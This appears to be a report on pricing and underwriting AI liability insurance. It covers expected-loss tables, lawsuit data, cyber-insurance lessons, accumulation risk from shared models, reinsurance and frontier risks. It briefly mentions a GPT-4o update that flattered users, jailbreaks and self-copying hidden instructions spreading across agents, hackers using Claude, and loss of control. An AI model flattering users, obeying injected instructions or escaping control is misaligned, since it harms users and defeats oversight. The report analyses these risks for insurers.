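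Probability comes from performance evaluations. Insurers usually measure exposure by a company's revenue or headcount, but Trout and colleagues would rather measure it by how much the company uses AI, such as the number of conversations or requests to a model. Two shops with the same revenue are very different risks if one has an agent serving every customer and the other uses AI to summarize a few documents.

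The electronics shop's agent has 200,000 conversations a year and can fail in several ways, so the underwriter needs an expected loss for each. All the numbers here are hypothetical:

| Failure | Severity | Probability per conversation | Failures a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the shop didn't owe | $80 | 0.2% | 400 | $32,000 |
| Wrong answer that leads to a claim | $400 | 0.01% | 20 | $8,000 |
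| Disclosure of another customer's data | $10,000 | 0.0005% | 1 | $10,000 |

The total is $50,000. The underwriter multiplies it by 0.8 because the shop caps its daily refunds and keeps good logs, by 0.9 because retail is less risky than industries such as finance, and by an accumulation loading of 1.5 for the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. This gives $54,000. With a profit margin of 10% of the premium, the premium is $54,000 ÷ 0.9 = $60,000, or 30 cents a conversation.

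That leaves nothing for commissions. If the broker and the MGA keep 35% of the premium between them, as in the earlier example, the underwriter has to divide by 0.55 instead, and the premium is about $98,000.

The adjustments depend more on judgment than the expected loss does. Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to 25% for good security in cyber insurance, and nuclear plant premiums that differ by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. An underwriter can easily count the same safeguard twice. If a filter checked the agent's replies during the tests, the measured error rate already reflects it. The discount should be for safeguards the tests couldn't show, such as the daily cap on refunds.

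The evidence behind the three rows also varies in quality. The refund rate is a rough but usable estimate, based on 4 errors in 2,000 test conversations. The testers saw no disclosures, which is consistent with anything from zero to 300 a year, or up to $3 million in losses. The underwriter's figure of one a year has to come from other evidence, such as data breaches at similar shops.

A deductible makes this problem worse. If the shop pays the first $1,000 of each claim, it covers all the refunds and wrong answers itself, which tests measure well. The insurer's expected loss is then $9,000, all of it from disclosures, which tests measure badly. Munich Re's guarantees avoid this because they pay based on the total error rate, which includes small errors. The formula has no term for a deductible or a limit, so an insurer would need a further step to price a real policy.

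### Why capital doesn't fit the formula

The formula charges for extreme losses by multiplying the expected loss, but the capital an insurer needs doesn't grow in proportion to expected loss. Suppose an insurer covers 200 shops like this one, with total expected losses of $10 million a year. There is also a 1-in-100 chance each year that a flaw the shops share will cost $300 million.

The flaw adds $3 million to the expected loss, which by itself would require a loading of 1.3. The insurer also needs about $300 million of capital to survive a year in which the flaw causes losses. If investors want an 8% return on that capital, the premium must include another $24 million a year, which raises the loading to about 3.7.

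If the chance were 1 in 300 instead, the flaw would add only $1 million to the expected loss, and a regulator that required insurers to survive a 1-in-200 year would not make them hold capital for it. A loading of 1.1 would then satisfy the regulator, though the flaw could still bankrupt the insurer.

Trout and colleagues call their formula schematic. An insurer can't work out the right loading by testing the shop's agent, because the loading depends on what else the insurer covers.

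### Testudo starts from lawsuits

Testudo starts with litigation rather than test results. Ross says the company's software scans US litigation data to find where liability is arising. Insurance Times describes a database that also covers regulatory issues and incidents.

Testudo hasn't published how it turns these records into a price, but a simple method might start with last year's lawsuits. Suppose 30,000 retailers used chatbots and 60 were sued over them, at an average cost of $500,000 including legal fees. The expected cost was then $1,000 per retailer. The insurer would also have to allow for growth in lawsuits.

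The expected cost depends heavily on the growth rate. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that a study by Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo found that generative AI lawsuits in the United States grew 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. At 59% growth, next year's expected cost would be $1,590 per retailer, and at 137% it would be $2,370. Testudo's own figure for January to April 2025 was 81%, according to Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025), so an insurer that set its prices that spring would have found them much too low by December.

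Lawsuits provide evidence of who sues and what it costs, which tests can't. They also suit Testudo's policy, which pays for claims made while the policy runs. Testudo therefore most needs to predict next year's lawsuits, even if some of them are over mistakes that chatbots made years earlier.

But even the number of lawsuits is uncertain. The Gallagher Re study counts just over 700 from 2020 to 2025, while Trout and colleagues give about 800 for 2025 alone. AI Law Wiki's *News AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) lists 94 cases filed in federal district courts in 2025, and J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) counts 42 new ones in the second quarter of 2026. These counts cover different courts and kinds of AI. An insurer also needs to know how many companies could have been sued, which court records don't show. If only 10,000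 retailers used chatbots in the example, the expected cost per retailer would be three times as high.

Many of the lawsuits are also against companies Testudo doesn't insure. It doesn't cover AI developers, and OpenAI is a defendant in 71 of the 168 federal cases on AI Law Wiki's list. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a Gallagher Re study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only use AI barely appear. Gallagher Re nonetheless says these companies carry most of the risk. That may be right, for instance if vendors' contracts leave their customers to pay, but Testudo would then be pricing a risk that has produced few lawsuits so far.

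Court records also leave out many losses. The shop's mistaken refunds would never reach a court, and companies often settle other disputes privately. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* notes that the parties in one of the leading wrongful death cases over generative AI have agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so an insurer can't use that settlement to estimate the cost of such a claim.

Finally, lawsuits against other companies can't show whether a particular shop's agent is any good. If two shops use the same model for the same purpose, an insurer relying on lawsuits might quote them the same price even though one agent fails ten times as often. The shop with the better agent then has a reason to seek a lower price from another insurer.

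An insurer can combine test results with claims records. If tests show that the agent gives wrong answers in 1% of conversations, and claims records suggest that one wrong answer in 100 leads to a claim, multiplying the two rates gives the 0.01% in the table. Armilla seems to be moving in this direction, since it keeps its own litigation database and recommends continuous evaluation of AI systems.

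### What claims have shown so far

The obvious way to check these methods is to compare insurers' prices with the claims they later paid, but nobody appears to have published a loss ratio (claims and related costs as a share of premiums) for an AI policy. There is no public study of whether systems with better test scores produce fewer claims. Trout and colleagues expect the first years of auditing to teach insurers "which evaluation methods are most predictive", so they evidently think nobody knows yet. They want regulators to make insurers report premiums and loss ratios for AI cover, as American regulators already do for cyber.

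Claims on ordinary policies don't show much about AI losses either. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AI is not among the top 20 causes in Allianz's claims data, though businesses rank it as their second biggest risk. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz says many AI losses are recorded as cyber, directors' and officers' or product liability claims, and that most insurers aren't set up to track them.

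Nobody can check whether Daum is right until insurers record whether AI played a part in a claim. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers are still silent on AI, so many have little reason to record this. If a policy treats a lawyer's mistake the same way whether or not a chatbot helped make it, the claims staff don't need to ask about the chatbot.

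Underwriters who insure lawyers report rising losses as the profession adopts AI, according to *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026).

Even if an MGA published its loss ratio, readers could learn little about its skill from the first few years. Suppose it sells 200 policies at $60,000 each, and each policy has a 1% chance a year of a $3 million claim. It should expect two claims a year and a loss ratio of 50%. By luck alone, it would have no claims in about 14% of years. In another 14%, it would have four or more claims and a loss ratio of at least 100%. A worse MGA, whose customers were twice as likely to have a claim, would still have two claims or fewer in 24% of years.

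### Incidents are growing more slowly than use

Because claims provide so little evidence, AIUC looked elsewhere. In an appendix to their report, Trout and colleagues compare the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use from 2023 to 2025, hoping to find a rate similar to road deaths per mile driven.

The incident index is an average of four series, each set to 1 in its first year where possible:

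- incidents in a public database that relies mainly on news reports
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and the same kind of reports
- lawsuits involving generative AI

The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the number of ChatGPT messages, the total amount of text and other data that models process, and what companies spend on access to models. Company spending gets double weight because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

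By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8, growing roughly 100% a year, and the usage index had reached 19.3, growing roughly 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%.

If an insurer's customers followed these averages, the insurer would have faced nearly four times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023. A flat annual premium set in 2023 would have been far too low by 2025. If the average cost of an incident stayed the same, a charge per conversation set in 2023 would have been about five times too high.

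The 80% fall is less certain than it looks. Trout and colleagues found that removing any one series still leaves a fall of between 69% and 89%. But if they remove both the public database and the lawsuits, the remaining data show a sharp rise in incidents per unit of use. They attribute this to gaps in the companies' figures for 2023. That is a fair explanation, but the rise also shows how much the result depends on news reports and lawsuits.

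The one comparison within a single company shows much less improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell by about 12%. OpenAI may have become better at catching misuse, in which case the true improvement was larger. The wider index probably overstates the improvement, because journalists lose interest in AI mistakes as they become routine, so fewer reach the public database.

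The index also combines very different kinds of events, such as banned accounts, which may be harms that Anthropic prevented, and lawsuits, in which somebody alleges harm. Most of the use is by consumers, so an insurer of business agents can't assume that those agents are improving at the same rate. Trout and colleagues describe their conclusion as directional but not definitive.

The index doesn't measure how much failures cost, and Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are growing. They contrast Air Canada's refund dispute with a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. The company says false statements by Google's AI search feature cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also brought wrongful death suits over chatbots. If failures became a fifth as common but each cost five times as much, the expected loss would stay the same, but the standard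 deviation of total losses would more than double. The formula would give the same premium, but the insurer would need much more capital.

### How much underwriters know about their customers

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, surveyed its members about AI in mid-2025 and received 144 responses. Of the respondents, 45% thought customers managed AI risk well enough to keep it acceptable in most cases, 37% thought customers did enough to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18% thought they did too little.

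Companies seem less confident about themselves. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders, only 21% said their companies had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. Trout and colleagues see the gap as a sign that underwriters underestimate the risk.

The gap may be smaller than it looks because the two surveys covered different topics. Deloitte asked about agents, which many companies had not yet adopted, while the Lloyd's survey covered everything from bad tax advice to self-driving cars. A company can also manage a simple chatbot adequately without a "mature" model for governing agents.

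The Lloyd's survey contains better evidence of a problem. In the scenario where AI gives a professional firm's clients bad advice, 89% of respondents thought the firms managed the risk adequately, but 33% didn't know whether the firms tested their AI properly. No scenario had more than 19 responses, so these percentages represent few people. Still, many respondents said the questions were hard to answer because insurers see little of how customers use AI and collect little data about it. An underwriter with so little information would have to guess several terms in the formula.

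### What cyber insurance suggests

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison with a longer record. It has existed in substantial form for about 20 years, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. Cyber insurers also have to price a technical risk that keeps changing.

Cyber insurers began with annual questionnaires, which soon went out of date. Over the past decade they have added software that takes minutes to scan a customer's systems from the outside. Some now scan continuously and warn customers about new weaknesses, or get information directly from the customer's cloud provider. Many also require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think competition for customers delayed these requirements, and that introducing them earlier might have lessened the wave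 of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

Trout and colleagues argue that selecting customers carefully and helping them with security lead to fewer and smaller claims. They use figures from the association of US state insurance regulators for the 20 largest cyber insurance groups between 2018 and 2024. The quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29% below the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread.

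But if you rank insurers by loss ratio, the top quarter of them will look better than the bottom quarter even if all are equally skilled. If luck alone gave each insurer's loss ratio a standard deviation of 22 points, the best five of 20 would beat the worst five by about 53 points on average. A bad year for ransomware would widen the gap, because insurers would differ more in how many large claims they happened to get. It would be better evidence of skill if the same insurers stayed near the top year after year. Trout and colleagues say that Beazley and Corvus, two specialists that help customers with security, report similarly low loss ratios, but two examples aren't enough to show that skill is the cause.

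A low loss ratio can also come from high prices. An insurer that doubles its premiums and keeps the same customers will halve its loss ratio without making anyone more secure.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a much more pessimistic lesson in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They are among the scholars who doubt that cyber insurers have done much to reduce harm by improving security. Trout and colleagues cite their work on several obstacles: insurers knew much less than their customers, kept incident data to themselves and struggled to agree on minimum protections. The technology also changed faster than insurers could update their loss models.

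Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham made a broader case against relying on insurers as regulators in 2022. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarizes their examples of insurers underpricing policies to win business, or encouraging customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. An AI certificate could encourage the same behavior if companies bought it mainly for the discount.

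Trout and colleagues reply that the differences between cyber insurers are too large for accurate pricing alone to explain. They also cite a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses at insured companies grew by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy grew by 250%. This evidence is more direct because it compares losses rather than loss ratios. But companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and insurers turn away some of the careless ones.

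They also argue that crime makes cyber a particularly hard case. Insurance that pays ransoms can encourage more attacks by making ransomware more profitable. By contrast, no criminal benefits when a chatbot invents a returns policy, and insurers can share hallucination rates without helping attackers. The argument is weaker for an agent that pays refunds, since fraudsters will look for ways to exploit it.

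Neither side's evidence quite shows whether test results predict losses. An insurer could predict losses accurately and charge careless customers more without preventing any losses, so Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about prevention don't show that tests are useless for pricing. However, poor data and rapid change also make prediction harder, and cyber insurers had years to work on both problems.

### A one-year price for a technology that changes in months

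METR, which measures what AI models can do, reported in November 2026 that the length of task models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and counts a task as one a model can complete if the model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software.

If the length of tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold during a one-year policy. If an insurer tests an agent that can handle three-hour tasks at the start of the policy, the newest agents would handle tasks of about 30 hours by the end.

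This doesn't make the shop's agent ten times as risky. The shop may keep the same model all year, and a better one might make fewer mistakes about refunds. The risk changes mainly because companies give better agents more to do. For example, the shop might let its agent negotiate with suppliers. The underwriter never tested that, and a mistake there could cost far more than an $80 refund.

Growth in use can also make the premium too low. If the shop's agent started at a rate of 200,000 conversations a year and its use grew 350% a year, as in AIUC's usage index, it would handle about 465,000 conversations during the policy. At 30 cents each, the premium should have been about $140,000, but the shop would have paid $60,000.

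Charging per conversation fixes this part of the problem. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get the necessary figures from the companies that supply the models, much as some car insurers track driving. A supplier can also see which model version a customer uses, whether the customer has switched off the content filter, and how often the agent takes important actions such as moving money. The insurer could use this information to spot a change in risk before renewal.

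Shorter policies would also help, since METR's measure grows by a factor of only about 1.8 over three months. But a company that has built its customer service around an agent may not want to renegotiate its insurance every quarter.

Claims data goes out of date quickly because AI agents are improving so fast. If lawsuits take 18 months to arrive, they concern agents whose longest feasible tasks were about 1/32 as long as those current agents can do. If the trend continues, a three-year delay would make that about 1/1,000. An insurer that waits for a long claims history before trusting its prices will have data on systems that hardly anyone still uses.

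The shop's frequent errors are a partial exception. Its agent has nearly 4,000 conversations a week, twice as many as the testers ran, so an insurer could update the refund error rate every week by checking the agent's logs. It couldn't do this for disclosures of customer data. Those would happen once a year, so the shop would probably replace the agent before the insurer had seen enough of them to know whether its estimate was right.

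## When one model failure hits many policies at once

An insurer can estimate the electronics shop's losses correctly and still go bankrupt, because the fault that hits the shop may hit hundreds of the insurer's other customers in the same week. Insurers call this accumulation risk. They control it for hurricanes by limiting how many houses they cover on one coast. But companies that share an AI model may be in different countries and industries, and their application forms may not show that they have anything in common.

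### How separate customers come to share a risk

Suppose the shop's refund agent, a law firm's research assistant and a clinic's booking line all run on one foundation model. If the developer changes the model, all three may start behaving differently at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, and many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later, as Trout and colleagues recount. Developers also retire old models, which pushes every business that relies on one to switch at about the same time.

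Customers can also share a cloud provider or a tool for building agents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on, so an outage at one of them could stop agents built on different models. Researchers found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's tool for building agents, that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with it.

A single jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules, may work on models from several developers. Hidden instructions can copy themselves from one AI agent to the next. So far researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss. A court ruling that widens liability for AI could also raise the expected claims on every policy, even if no model fails.

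Agents can also cause losses by reacting to one another. If two retailers each tell a pricing agent to undercut the other by 1%, both agents may pass their tests, but once they compete, they will halve the price of a television in 69 rounds. Trout and colleagues compare such feedback to the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused, and estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study these failures full-time.

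Many application developers reduce the risk by keeping a backup model from another provider. This works well in an outage, because software can detect that the main model isn't responding and switch to the backup. But nothing triggers the switch if the main model gives a confident but wrong answer.

### How concentrated the model market is

Trout and colleagues say that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 95% of what companies spend on access to models through APIs, up from 88% a year earlier. Over that year, the chance that two randomly chosen dollars of this spending went to the same provider rose from 28% to about 41%. Menlo ranks Anthropic first and is an investor in the company.

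OpenAI came first in other surveys. An earlier one by the investment firm a16z found that about 56% of companies' spending on models went to OpenAI. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for building agents. OpenAI also led that survey, and Anthropic came well behind Google.

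Market shares by spending are also a poor guide for an insurer with many ordinary customers, because they mostly describe a few heavy users. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment data from the business customers of Ramp, a spending management company, and reports that the top 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
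|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on model access, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| The same, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Companies' main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Ramp customers that pay the provider, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given |

In the Ramp data, 56.8% of businesses pay for some AI. At least 28.6% must therefore pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is half of those that pay for any. A second model kept as a backup reduces the risk from an outage. But a company that writes software with one model and answers customers with the other is exposed to faults in both.

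Open models, which companies can run on their own machines, reduce the concentration more than their share of spending would indicate. Menlo puts them at 4% of spending but 19% of use. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news article on Menlo's findings, explains that open models cost less than a fifth as much as closed ones per unit of text. It also reports that Menlo surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers.

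### A thousand policies with the same average loss

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It pays an average of 10 claims a year, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3 claims, and a 1-in-200 bad year costs about $19 million.

Now suppose half of the average comes from one shared fault. Each year there is a 1% chance that the fault appears and hits 500 policies at once, which adds 0.01 × 500 × $1 million = $5 million to the average. Each policy also has a 0.5% chance of a claim of its own, which adds the other $5 million. The insurer doesn't know which 500 customers share the fault, so as far as it can tell, each policy still has a 1% chance of a claim.

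| | Independent claims | Half from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim on each policy | 1% | 1% |
| Average annual claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3 million | $50 million |
| 1-in-200 year, 1,000 policies | $19 million | About $500 million |
| 1-in-200 year, 10,000 policies | $127 million | About $5 billion |

The last row assumes that the fault still hits half the policies. Growth makes the insurer safer when claims are independent, because total claims in the bad year fall from 1.9 to 1.3 times the average. With the shared fault, they stay at about 50 times the average however many policies the insurer sells.

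To survive the bad year, the insurer needs $9 million of capital with independent claims and $490 million with the fault. To earn the same 8% return on that capital, it has to charge each policy about $700 in the first case and $39,000 in the second, on top of $10,000 for expected claims.

A good record can hide the problem, as with the gearbox model that might suddenly fail. The insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without seeing the fault. Claims in those years would average only $5 million, which would tempt the insurer to cut prices and sell more policies.

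Testing each customer's system wouldn't reveal the fault either. Even a perfect test would give 1% in both columns, because it measures how likely one customer is to have a claim. The insurer also needs to know whether two customers are likely to have claims at the same time.

An insurer could look for shared weaknesses by running two customers' agents through the same test conversations and comparing which ones they fail. Suppose each agent fails 40 of 2,000 conversations. If the failures were unrelated, the agents would have about one in common (40 × 40 ÷ 2,000 = 0.8). If they have 30 in common, they probably share a weakness, though some of the overlap may come from conversations that would confuse any model. Separate reports would show only that each agent fails 2% of the time. The comparison still can't detect faults that later updates will introduce.

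The reinsurance broker Lockton Re and Armilla reach a similar conclusion in *Ready or Not*, a report Lockton Re (2026) announced in February. Asia Insurance Review quotes their warning that performance metrics, assessments of customers' risk management and loss histories "become unreliable indicators when applied to AI systemic risk". According to Carrier Management, they advise underwriters to look at the whole portfolio: which models customers share, how exposed they are to a coordinated attack, and how quickly anyone would detect a failure.

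Armilla's business depends on testing systems one at a time, so its admission that such tests miss the risk of one failure hitting many policies deserves some weight. Its co-founder Baiju Devani says the question is "not whether AI will create systemic risk events, but when". The report offers no record of losses to support that certainty, and it also argues for treating AI as a separate class of risk, which would benefit Armilla.

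### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

The closest real event to a shared AI model failure involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that grounded planes and shut businesses around the world. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Healthcare companies accounted for $1.94 billion of that estimate and airlines for $0.86 billion.

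Insurance covered only a small part of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix put the insured share at 10% to 20%, or [$540 million to $1.08 billion], while the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2024) estimated $300 million to $1 billion for the whole industry. The risk modeler CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, or 3% to 10% of the world's $15 billion in annual cyber premiums. CyberCube said this could be the largest single loss in the 20-year history of explicit cyber insurance, but that the outage was still far smaller than the events for which leading insurers hold capital (Insurance Journal, *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says*, 2024).

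Insurers' losses from the CrowdStrike outage were limited partly because cyber policies usually pay for an outage only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, and many companies had recovered enough by then to reduce their claims. The outage also affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance, according to Guy Carpenter figures reported in Insurance Insider US's *CrowdStrike industry loss estimated at $300mn-$1bn*. If a similar fault hit ten times as many companies at the same average cost, insurers would owe $3 billion to $10 billion.

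An outage at an AI provider might cost less per company, since many could do the work by hand for a day. Wrong answers are harder to notice than an outage. If an update made a bank's model overvalue homes, the bank may not notice for months. A waiting period wouldn't protect the insurer from the resulting lawsuits, which could keep arriving for years.

### Limits, exclusions and the logs they depend on

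Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning AI agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, they couldn't absorb a failure at an AI supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. Even at $10 million each, a thousand claims would total $10 billion, two thirds of annual cyber premiums at the time of the CrowdStrike outage. In *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, Kalinich (2025) described to the US Senate a broader scenario in which AI causes job losses and market turmoil along with a wave of liability claims.

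Trout and colleagues say insurers currently manage accumulation with low limits and exclusions. An aggregate limit caps what one customer can claim in a year, however many people its agent harms. In the example, an insurer with a $1 million aggregate limit on each policy would still owe $500 million, because all 500 customers would claim the full $1 million. The insurer could instead cap its total payments for one event at, say, $50 million. It would then stay solvent, but each customer would get $100,000 for a $1 million loss.

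Trout and colleagues recommend excluding failures of upstream models, which would remove the shared fault from the insurer's books. The insurer's loss in the bad year would fall to about $12 million, and the customers would bear the $500 million themselves. Chubb's version covers some AI incidents but excludes those that could be "widespread", according to Tom's Hardware. Under wording like that, whether the shop gets paid may depend on how many other companies its problem could have affected, which the shop cannot know.

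To apply an upstream exclusion, someone has to show that the model failed and not the customer's own setup. Suppose the shop rewrites its refund agent's instructions on Friday, the developer updates the model on Saturday, and on Monday the agent starts giving money away. If the shop has kept good logs, an investigator can replay 1,000 of Monday's conversations with each combination of model and instructions, and count the refunds the shop didn't owe:

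| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 3 |
| New model | 4 | 60 |

Neither change did much harm alone. The insurer will argue that the update caused the loss, because the new instructions produced only 3 bad refunds with the old model. The shop will argue that its own instructions caused it, because the updated model produced only 4 bad refunds with the old instructions. The exclusion gives the shop an odd incentive to blame itself. Even perfect evidence won't settle the claim unless the policy specifies how to treat a loss that required both changes.

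Most disputes would have much worse evidence. The replay needs the exact version of the model, the agent's instructions, every document and message it read, and a record of each reply and payment. The model's name isn't enough, because a developer can change a model without renaming it. If the developer has retired the old version, nobody can run the test in the top row of the table. Chubb warns in its guide for buyers that complex evidence may also raise the cost of defending AI claims.

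The shop controls most of the logs, and courts generally interpret exclusions against the insurer. If evidence were missing for half of the 500 claims, the insurer might have to pay $250 million that it thought it had excluded. The insurer could protect itself by making adequate logging a condition of cover. Trout and colleagues also suggest requiring a structured forensic report before the insurer settles a major claim.

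### Reinsurance and the meaning of one event

An insurer can pass part of the loss to a reinsurer, but the reinsurer may be taking on the same risk from other insurers. If ten insurers each sold 1,000 policies like those above and passed half of every claim to one reinsurer, the shared fault would cost that reinsurer $2.5 billion. Munich Re already backs several of the AI insurance products on the market. *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* (Bolivar) reports the broker's warning that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at once, and that these losses are hard to model with existing methods.

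Reinsurance against catastrophes often pays per event, so the contract has to define an event. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay up to $200 million of each event's cost above the first $50 million, and one model failure leads to 500 claims of $1 million each. If the claims count as one event, the insurer recovers $200 million and bears the other $300 million. If they count as 500 separate events, none reaches $50 million, and the insurer bears all $500 million.

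Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider a clause naming the factor that makes separate losses count as one event. "The same model update" would be fairly precise, but would exclude losses from an attack that worked on several models. "The same provider" would be easier to prove, but could combine a wrong refund in March with an unrelated data leak in October. Whatever the wording, the clause only determines how the insurer and reinsurer divide the loss, and the insurer still pays any amount above the reinsurer's limit.

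### Counting the exposure

An insurer that knew which model each customer used could stop selling to users of one provider before they made up half its customers. But if nearly all customers use one of three providers, the insurer can do no better than an even split. A fault that hit all the customers of one provider would then affect about 333 policies instead of 500, and still cost $333 million. Spreading policies across providers also wouldn't protect the insurer from a jailbreak that works on all of them.

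Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depends on the same models, cloud hosts, tools and data sources. A questionnaire would reveal only some of these dependencies, because a policyholder may not know which model its software vendor uses, and the vendor may switch models during the year. Insurers would also have to count the silent cover in their ordinary policies.

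Lloyd's measures other risks that could hit many policies at once by making syndicates estimate their losses from hypothetical disasters. The *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* for 2026 include windstorms, earthquakes, terrorism and cyber risks, which every syndicate must report, but none mentions AI. Each syndicate must also write two scenarios of its own for large losses that Lloyd's scenarios don't cover, and could use one for a model failure.

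Lloyd's reporting rules cap a syndicate's estimated loss from a standard scenario, before reinsurance, at 80% of its required capital plus profit. After reinsurance, the cap is 30%. These caps do not apply to scenarios that syndicates write for themselves, which leaves a gap in the controls. A syndicate with $100 million of required capital plus profit could therefore report a $60 million loss after reinsurance from its own AI scenario without breaching the 30% cap, although part of that loss might also appear under cyber or liability.

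Another change could matter more for AI. In 2026 Lloyd's began collecting data to judge whether a syndicate's exposure to man-made catastrophes is material based on the risk itself, not premiums alone. The 1,000 policies might bring in only $15 million in premiums, a minor amount for a large syndicate, but one fault could cost $500 million.

Lloyd's is also revising its cyber scenarios. Lloyd's performance chief, Rachel Turk, urged caution in May because there are no historical catastrophe losses to check the assumptions against, according to Wells (2026) in *Lloyd’s warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*. ANZIIF's *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026) reports that boards in the Lloyd's market rank AI second among their risks, behind geopolitics.

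Regulators have mostly issued warnings so far. A European Systemic Risk Board study, cited in Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*, describes the few large AI providers as single points of failure. Trout and colleagues, echoing a committee of the British parliament, want the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority to commission AI catastrophe scenarios with loss estimates. They point out that the US Federal Insurance Office already gives insurers a terrorist attack to model each year and could choose one that involves AI. Such an exercise would cover only the chosen attack, and an insurer that doesn't know which AI models its customers use would have to guess its share of the loss.

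## Whether these methods extend to catastrophic losses from frontier AI

When a shared model fault costs an insurer $500 million, the loss is still made up of ordinary claims over wrong refunds and bad advice. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, could face losses of a different kind. Someone might use a model to make a pathogen or to break into thousands of hospitals and banks. A cyberattack or a faulty agent might take down a power grid. A model might also start to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, which researchers call loss of control.

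The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. According to Trout and colleagues, in November 2025 Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its model Claude against dozens of targets, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Five months later the company announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. With its help, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. For biological attacks, Covid indicates the possible scale of losses. Trout and colleagues put the pandemic's direct health-related losses at over $10 trillion for the United States alone.

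### The $50 billion line

Insurers call a loss catastrophic once it reaches hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without overwhelming them. They class risks above about $50 billion as societal-scale and consider them nearly impossible for private companies to insure.

The $50 billion figure is a rule of thumb. American property and liability insurers hold about $1.1 trillion of capital, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, so a loss of that size would take less than 5% of it. But the same capital also has to cover hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, or about $60 billion in today's money. Insurers survived, but many then excluded terrorism from their policies. The $50 billion figure may therefore mark the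 point where insurers stop selling cover, well before they run out of money.

It also matters whether one counts all economic losses or only insured ones. In a 2023 scenario, Lloyd's estimated that a major cyberattack would cost the US economy $1.1 trillion over five years. The same year, the cyber insurer Coalition estimated that American insurers would pay about $30 billion in a 1-in-250 year. An attack could severely damage a country's economy while insurers' share stayed below the threshold, because most of the victims' losses would be uninsured.

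### What frontier developers carry now

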